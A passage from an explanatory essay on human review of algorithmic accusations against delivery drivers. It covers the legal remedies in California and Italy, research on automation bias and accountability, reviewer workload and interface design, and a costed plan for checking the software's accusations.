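Defamation is the only claim in the table that he could realistically bring against the reviewer personally. California law protects accusations that people at a company share in good faith for a legitimate reason, so he would have to show malice, for instance that she repeated the accusation without reasonable grounds for believing it. If she had merely trusted the software, he would probably lose, and section 2802 would normally require the company to pay for her defence.

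### The same claim in Italy

Suppose the driver works in Italy instead and earns €2,000 a month. The company has to set out its accusation in writing and give him at least five days to respond before it can dismiss him for misconduct. If it dismisses him anyway, he has 60 days to challenge the dismissal in writing and a further 180 days to take the case to court or seek conciliation.

The driver would sue the company. Dagnino notes that Article 41, which requires a person with effective and autonomous powers to make the final decision, binds only the employer, so the driver cannot use it against the reviewer or the supplier. He can also exercise his right to an explanation from the company, preferably before the 60 days run out. A poor explanation would help him in court, but it would not necessarily make the dismissal void. Domani cautions that not every irregularity in the use of an algorithm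 automatically voids a dismissal.

Under the ordinary rules of evidence, the worker would have to prove the facts that make the dismissal void, even though the company holds the records. A log showing that the reviewer closed his file after a minute would be strong evidence for him, so in practice the company will need its own evidence that she made a real decision.

He also has an argument that doesn't depend on Article 41. Italian law requires the employer to prove that it had a valid reason for a dismissal. If the employer cannot show that he took the parcel, he can win even if a careful reviewer spent a whole day on his file. This is very different from California, where a reasonable mistake can be a complete defence.

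Suppose the driver was hired after March 2015, remains unemployed, and a court decides his case 18 months after the dismissal. If the dismissal was void under Article 41, the company must reinstate him and pay him for all 18 months, or €36,000. If the reviewer genuinely decided to dismiss him but the theft never happened, he also gets his job back, but the law caps his back pay at 12 months, or €24,000. In either case he can choose a further 15 months' pay, worth €30,000, instead of returning. Article 41 adds €12,000 to an innocent driver's claim. It matters far more to a driver who did steal, because he would probably recover nothing without it.

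He could also claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR if the company broke the rules on automated decisions and this harmed him, though he could not recover the same wages twice. To avoid liability, the company would have to prove that it was not in any way responsible for the harm. A supplier that only processes data on the company's behalf is liable under that article if it broke its own duties or ignored the company's lawful instructions. If the supplier did neither and the driver has suffered only financial loss, he will probably recover nothing from it, even though the accusation came from its software.

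## Designing oversight that a person can carry out

A court can award an innocent driver his lost pay, but only long after he loses his job. The delivery company could keep most innocent drivers from losing their jobs by changing what its reviewer sees, how many files she gets and what she is held responsible for. Experiments support some of the usual measures, while the case for others is mainly arithmetic.

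### Judging the case first

An overseer can record her own judgement before seeing the system's recommendation, so that she has to study the evidence. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this design in 2021, along with two others that made people wait for an AI system's advice or showed it only on request. These designs, known as cognitive forcing, reduced overreliance more than explaining the advice did, but participants gave the most effective ones the worst ratings. Faas and colleagues mention cognitive forcing as a way to let overseers use more of their skills.

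Hiding the recommendation would achieve little at the delivery company, because the reviewer knows that the software has flagged every driver in her queue. For hiding it to work, the company would have to mix in files on drivers the software had not flagged. Adding one such file for every four flagged ones would mean ten more files a day, which would take seven and a half hours to check properly.

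A quicker version would show the reviewer the delivery scan, the van's location and the driver's account, then ask her where she thinks the parcel went before showing her the software's explanation. This would add almost no time to a 45-minute check, but in a one-minute check her first judgement would be a guess.

### Prompts that name the likely error

In Skitka's flight experiments, an explanation of typical errors helped, but the word "Verify" on the screen changed nothing. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) found something similar when participants selected job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who learned that the system could make errors checked its output more thoroughly, but those who were told they were responsible for the decision did not.

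Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants. This is a correlation, and careful people may both check more and choose better. Kupfer and colleagues also recommend showing reviewers data that is less aggregated, such as an applicant's separate results instead of one overall score.

A useful prompt at the delivery company might therefore read: "Scanners sometimes log parcels during loading. Where was the van at 14:10?" The reviewer can answer only by opening the location record. Someone has to identify the software's errors and keep the prompts up to date. A reviewer who looks only for the listed errors may still miss a new one.

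### Planting known errors

Airports test baggage screeners by adding images of fictional weapons to X-ray scans. An employer can test reviewers the same way by planting files it knows are wrong. Ten such files are enough to expose someone who approves everything, but measuring how good a reviewer is takes many more.

If she catches eight of ten planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. If she catches 32 of 40, the range narrows to between 64% and 91%. At two planted files a week, the larger test runs for 20 weeks and takes 30 hours of her time.

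Planting errors in the files a reviewer checks tests her work and may also improve it, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The planted files should concern fictional drivers, so that missing an error cannot lead to a penalty for a real person. The company should tell reviewers that it runs these tests. If the results are poor, it should change the working conditions first.

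### Caseloads and second reviewers

The main reason to limit a reviewer's files is that she can properly check only ten a day. If the limit applies only to her, unchecked files pile up, so the software must also stop issuing accusations once the queue is full. The employer then has to pay more reviewers or leave some fraud unpursued.

A light caseload does not necessarily keep reviewers interested. The tutors in Faas and colleagues' study had to review only five conversations a week and found this manageable, yet one called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". At that minimum, the eight tutors would have read 480 of the assistant's 2,493 conversations in twelve weeks, about a fifth. Reviewing a sample may be enough to improve a learning assistant, but if each file accuses someone of wrongdoing, it leaves most of the accused unprotected.

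Adding a second reviewer helps less than employers might expect. A second crew member made no measurable difference in Skitka's flight task. One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to try less hard in a group. Skitka cites an experiment in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting flashes on a screen as they did alone. Her co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, much as a second manager has other work to do.

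Two reviewers are more useful if each reaches a conclusion without seeing the other's. Even then, every file should be checked once before any is checked twice. If one accusation in ten is wrong and a proper check catches three-quarters of the wrong ones, checking an unread file exposes an error 7.5% of the time. An accusation that a colleague has already checked and approved has only a 2.7% chance of being wrong, so checking it again exposes an error about 2% of the time. That figure is lower still if both reviewers overlook the same kinds of error.

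### Logging approvals as well as rejections

Asking the reviewer to give reasons for approvals as well as rejections keeps approval from being the easier choice, but it takes time. Writing a three-minute note on each of 40 files would take two hours, enough for nearly three proper checks. To save time, the software can log which records she opened, and she can add one sentence naming the fact that decided the case.

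A log helps catch errors only if someone studies it and tells reviewers how their decisions turned out. Faas and colleagues gave the tutors an inbox with comments on their feedback, and one tutor who valued it wanted comments more often. Managers who use the log to rank reviewers by minutes per file bring back the speed target that discourages careful checking.

### Whether accountability improves the work

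In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a flight simulation to test whether people rely less on an automated aid if they have to answer for their work. *Check the box!* reports that making people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, reports that accountability reduced errors of both omission and commission. A reviewer who answers only for the number of files she closes is not accountable for either her overall performance or the accuracy of her decisions.

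Later work partly supports this. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, except among students who were accountable for their work.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots did not significantly change how they performed in a simulator. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. They may have been more conscientious to begin with, so the result does not show that an employer can create this feeling. Imposing accountability could have had no significant effect because many of the pilots already took their responsibility seriously.

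Kupfer and colleagues' experiment suggests that a message about responsibility is too weak. Expecting to explain a decision to someone may work better, depending on who that is. Wilkins cites a review which found that accountability helps most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know the audience. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountability can also make decisions worse, because people anticipate what a third party wants. The delivery company's reviewer has a reason to approve if she answers to an operations director known to want thieves off the road.

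Wilkins also points out that most of these experiments were short and had an authority figure in the room. Nobody knows how long the effect would last in a job. Wilkins tried to remove the authority figure in an experiment where 40 participants played a computer game and half of them expected an interview afterwards. The two groups' scores differed, but they did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, and he calls the results inconclusive.

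Accountability can also push people towards decisions that are easy to defend. In defensive medicine, for example, doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. There is little direct evidence that overseers of automated decisions behave this way, but they can have a similar incentive. If the company disciplines its reviewer for every innocent driver she penalises but never for a thief she clears, her safest course is to reject all 30 files she has no time to read. That would save three innocent drivers and clear 27 guilty ones.

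If a company disciplines a reviewer for missing paperwork, she can avoid discipline by writing "all records considered" 40 times, whether or not she considered them. The company would do better to count both wrong approvals and wrong rejections, and to judge each decision by what she could have learned in the time she had. Someone outside the operations department should make that judgment.

### What better screens can do

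In 2025, Faas and colleagues ran four workshops to find out what overseers want from an interface. The twelve participants checked an AI system's marks on student answers, then discussed the work and built paper models of a better interface.

Their tendency to re-mark every answer came partly from habit, because the sheets looked like ordinary exams. Two groups therefore left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each mark. The overseer would change the marks she disagreed with and finalise the rest in one step. This might suit exam marking, but in a dismissal system it would let through every accusation she had not read. One group's idea of separating finding errors from correcting them would suit dismissals better, because a reviewer could pass a doubtful file to an investigator instead of approving it to save herself an hour's work.

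The goals overseers set themselves also affected how they felt. One participant looked for full marks that students did not deserve and felt bad about taking points away. Another tried to stop the system from failing students unjustly and had a better experience than the rest of the group. A company could likewise describe the reviewer's job as finding innocent drivers.

Faas and colleagues drew twelve considerations from these results and a theory of work design, such as varied tasks, feedback, contact with other overseers and a manageable workload. Some of them conflict. Several participants wanted to discuss cases with a human-like AI colleague, but the researchers warn that this may increase bias. The workshops collected wishes and impressions, and no one has shown that the proposed screens help people catch more errors.

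In a three-month study in 2026, Faas and colleagues tried some of these ideas in real work, giving the tutors five new features in the ninth week. The tutors most valued the filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. They had already been sharing anonymised conversations through private channels. Sharing personnel files that way could breach drivers' privacy, so an employer should provide a secure place to discuss them.

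The tutors could not tell from the screen alone what counted as a mistake. One noticed that what looked like a problem in one conversation looked like the opposite in another, and several asked for a common goal. Faas and colleagues conclude that someone in charge has to decide how the system should behave, because otherwise whichever overseer reads the file will decide. The delivery company has the same problem if a driver leaves a parcel with a neighbour and scans it as delivered. Until the company decides whether this is fraud, two careful reviewers can reach opposite conclusions, and planted errors cannot show which is right.

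The tutors used the new features for only about three weeks, and the study measured how they experienced the work. The results support using the filter and the shared page to make oversight less dull, which may help people stay attentive.

In a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs, systemic oversight looks for patterns and changes the system, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. At the delivery company, a reviewer would reject one false accusation. An analyst would notice that accusations from one depot often turn out to be false, and would have its scanners repaired. A compliance officer could suspend the software.

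For each layer, an organisation fills in a template describing who monitors what, how they assess risks, who decides and how they intervene. Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two official overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. The template can therefore help an organisation spot a flaw in its oversight plan, but the four trials did not measure whether overseers caught more errors after using it.

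### Green's case against oversight rules

In 2022, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and he argues that such requirements can do harm. The policies rely on people to correct the software, he says, although the evidence suggests that people cannot do so reliably. Allowing a faulty system on condition that someone watches it therefore makes the system look acceptable without fixing it. Agencies and suppliers can then blame the overseer for the harm. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* similarly warns that oversight can become "procedural theater".

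Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of human oversight. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

The experiments on hiring support much of his argument, although the recruiters at Jobindex reduced their software's gender gap. His proposal allows for such differences because he asks for evidence about the particular arrangement. It is harder to apply to private employers, which have no electorate, but a regulator, a works council or a union could give approval instead. A small firm might not be able to afford a trial, and a supplier's trial would provide little evidence about a reviewer with four times the workload.

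One reply to Green is that even imperfect review gives workers someone to appeal to. A driver who was in hospital on the day of an alleged theft can show a reviewer his discharge letter, and she can clear him even if she would not have found the mistake herself. If lawmakers abolished oversight duties and put nothing in their place, he might have nobody to show the letter to.

This is a good argument for giving him a hearing with someone who has time and authority. It does little to justify a hurried approval beforehand, which takes hours the same reviewer could spend listening to drivers. It also doesn't count against Green's proposal, since the company can test its system first and hear complaints afterwards.

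### When to drop the reviewer or the software

Letting software act immediately and giving workers a good way to appeal can be better than having a person review every decision first, if mistakes are small, easy to reverse and obvious to the worker. Suppose software decides 300 requests a day from drivers who want to swap shifts, and wrongly refuses six. Reviewing every request for five minutes would take 25 hours. If five of those six drivers appeal, along with ten who were correctly refused, a manager can spend 15 minutes on each appeal and finish in under four hours, though the driver who didn't appeal keeps a shift he should have been able to swap.

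Appeals work badly for dismissals because a driver can lose his income before anyone hears his case. They also work badly against discrimination, because a driver may never learn that colleagues of another ethnic group get better shifts.

Sometimes it is better to forbid the system. If software is supposed to detect dishonesty in a driver's voice, a reviewer has nothing independent to check its results against, and more time would not help her. The EU AI Act already bans software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A ban also makes sense if the harm is serious and tests show that overseers miss too many errors, or if a machine acts too fast for its operator to react.

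### The delivery company with 20 reviewer-hours

Suppose the delivery company can pay for 20 hours of review a day, enough for two full-time reviewers and one half-time. Checking every accusation properly would take 30 hours, so the company has to decide where a full check matters most.

A reviewer first makes the ten-minute comparison of scan and van location for every file. As before, it exposes a conflict in three of the four wrong files. Assume it also shows a conflict in three of the 36 right ones. She completes the 45-minute check on those six. In the other 34 cases, the company sends the driver the evidence and lets him respond before any penalty takes effect.

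About eight drivers a day will dispute the accusation if, as in the earlier example of review on request, half the innocent drivers and eight in 36 of the guilty ones do so. A different reviewer completes the check in each disputed case. Four of the day's 40 accusations come with a recommendation to dismiss the driver. The company also requires a full check of any of these four that nobody has fully checked yet, which adds about three a day.

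| Task | Files a day | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the scan with the van's location | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Complete the check where the records conflict | 6 | 35 | 210 |
| Complete the check where the driver disputes the accusation | 8 | 35 | 280 |
| Complete the check on remaining dismissals | 3 | 35 | 105 |
| Check a planted error | 1 | 45 | 45 |
| Breaks, notes and discussion of past mistakes | – | – | 160 |
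| Total | | | 1,200 |

If a full check always reveals the truth, wrong penalties fall from three a day to about 0.44, or from 15 a week to roughly two, neither of which is a dismissal. At $35 an hour, review costs $700 a day instead of $280, so the company pays about $165 for each wrong penalty it prevents, compared with the $40,000 in wages that the driver in the Californian example lost.

If the full checks catch only 80% of the errors that reach them, about six wrong penalties a week get through. The planted files would show this within a few months, and the analyst could then look for the kind of error that the reviewers miss.

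Drivers may also dispute more accusations once they see the evidence. The reviewers can fit about four more disputes into the day if they give up nearly all their breaks and discussion, which they should not do for long. If all 34 drivers objected, the work would take almost 31 hours. The company therefore needs a fixed rule that no disputed penalty takes effect before a full check, and that the software stops issuing accusations when the queue exceeds one day's work. This rule would let some thieves keep their jobs for longer, but it would prevent innocent drivers from losing pay because the reviewers were busy.

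Following Green's proposal, the company should test all this before it penalises anyone. It could run the software without consequences for a few weeks and have specialists fully investigate 200 of its accusations. That would take 150 hours and cost $5,250 at the same wage. If 20 of those accusations were wrong, the true share of wrong accusations would plausibly lie between 6% and 15%.

The company could then put the same 200 files through the new process, with reviewers who do not know the answers, and count how many of the 20 errors they find. The drivers' representatives should agree beforehand on how many the reviewers may miss. If they miss more, the company should change the process and test it again, or do without the software.
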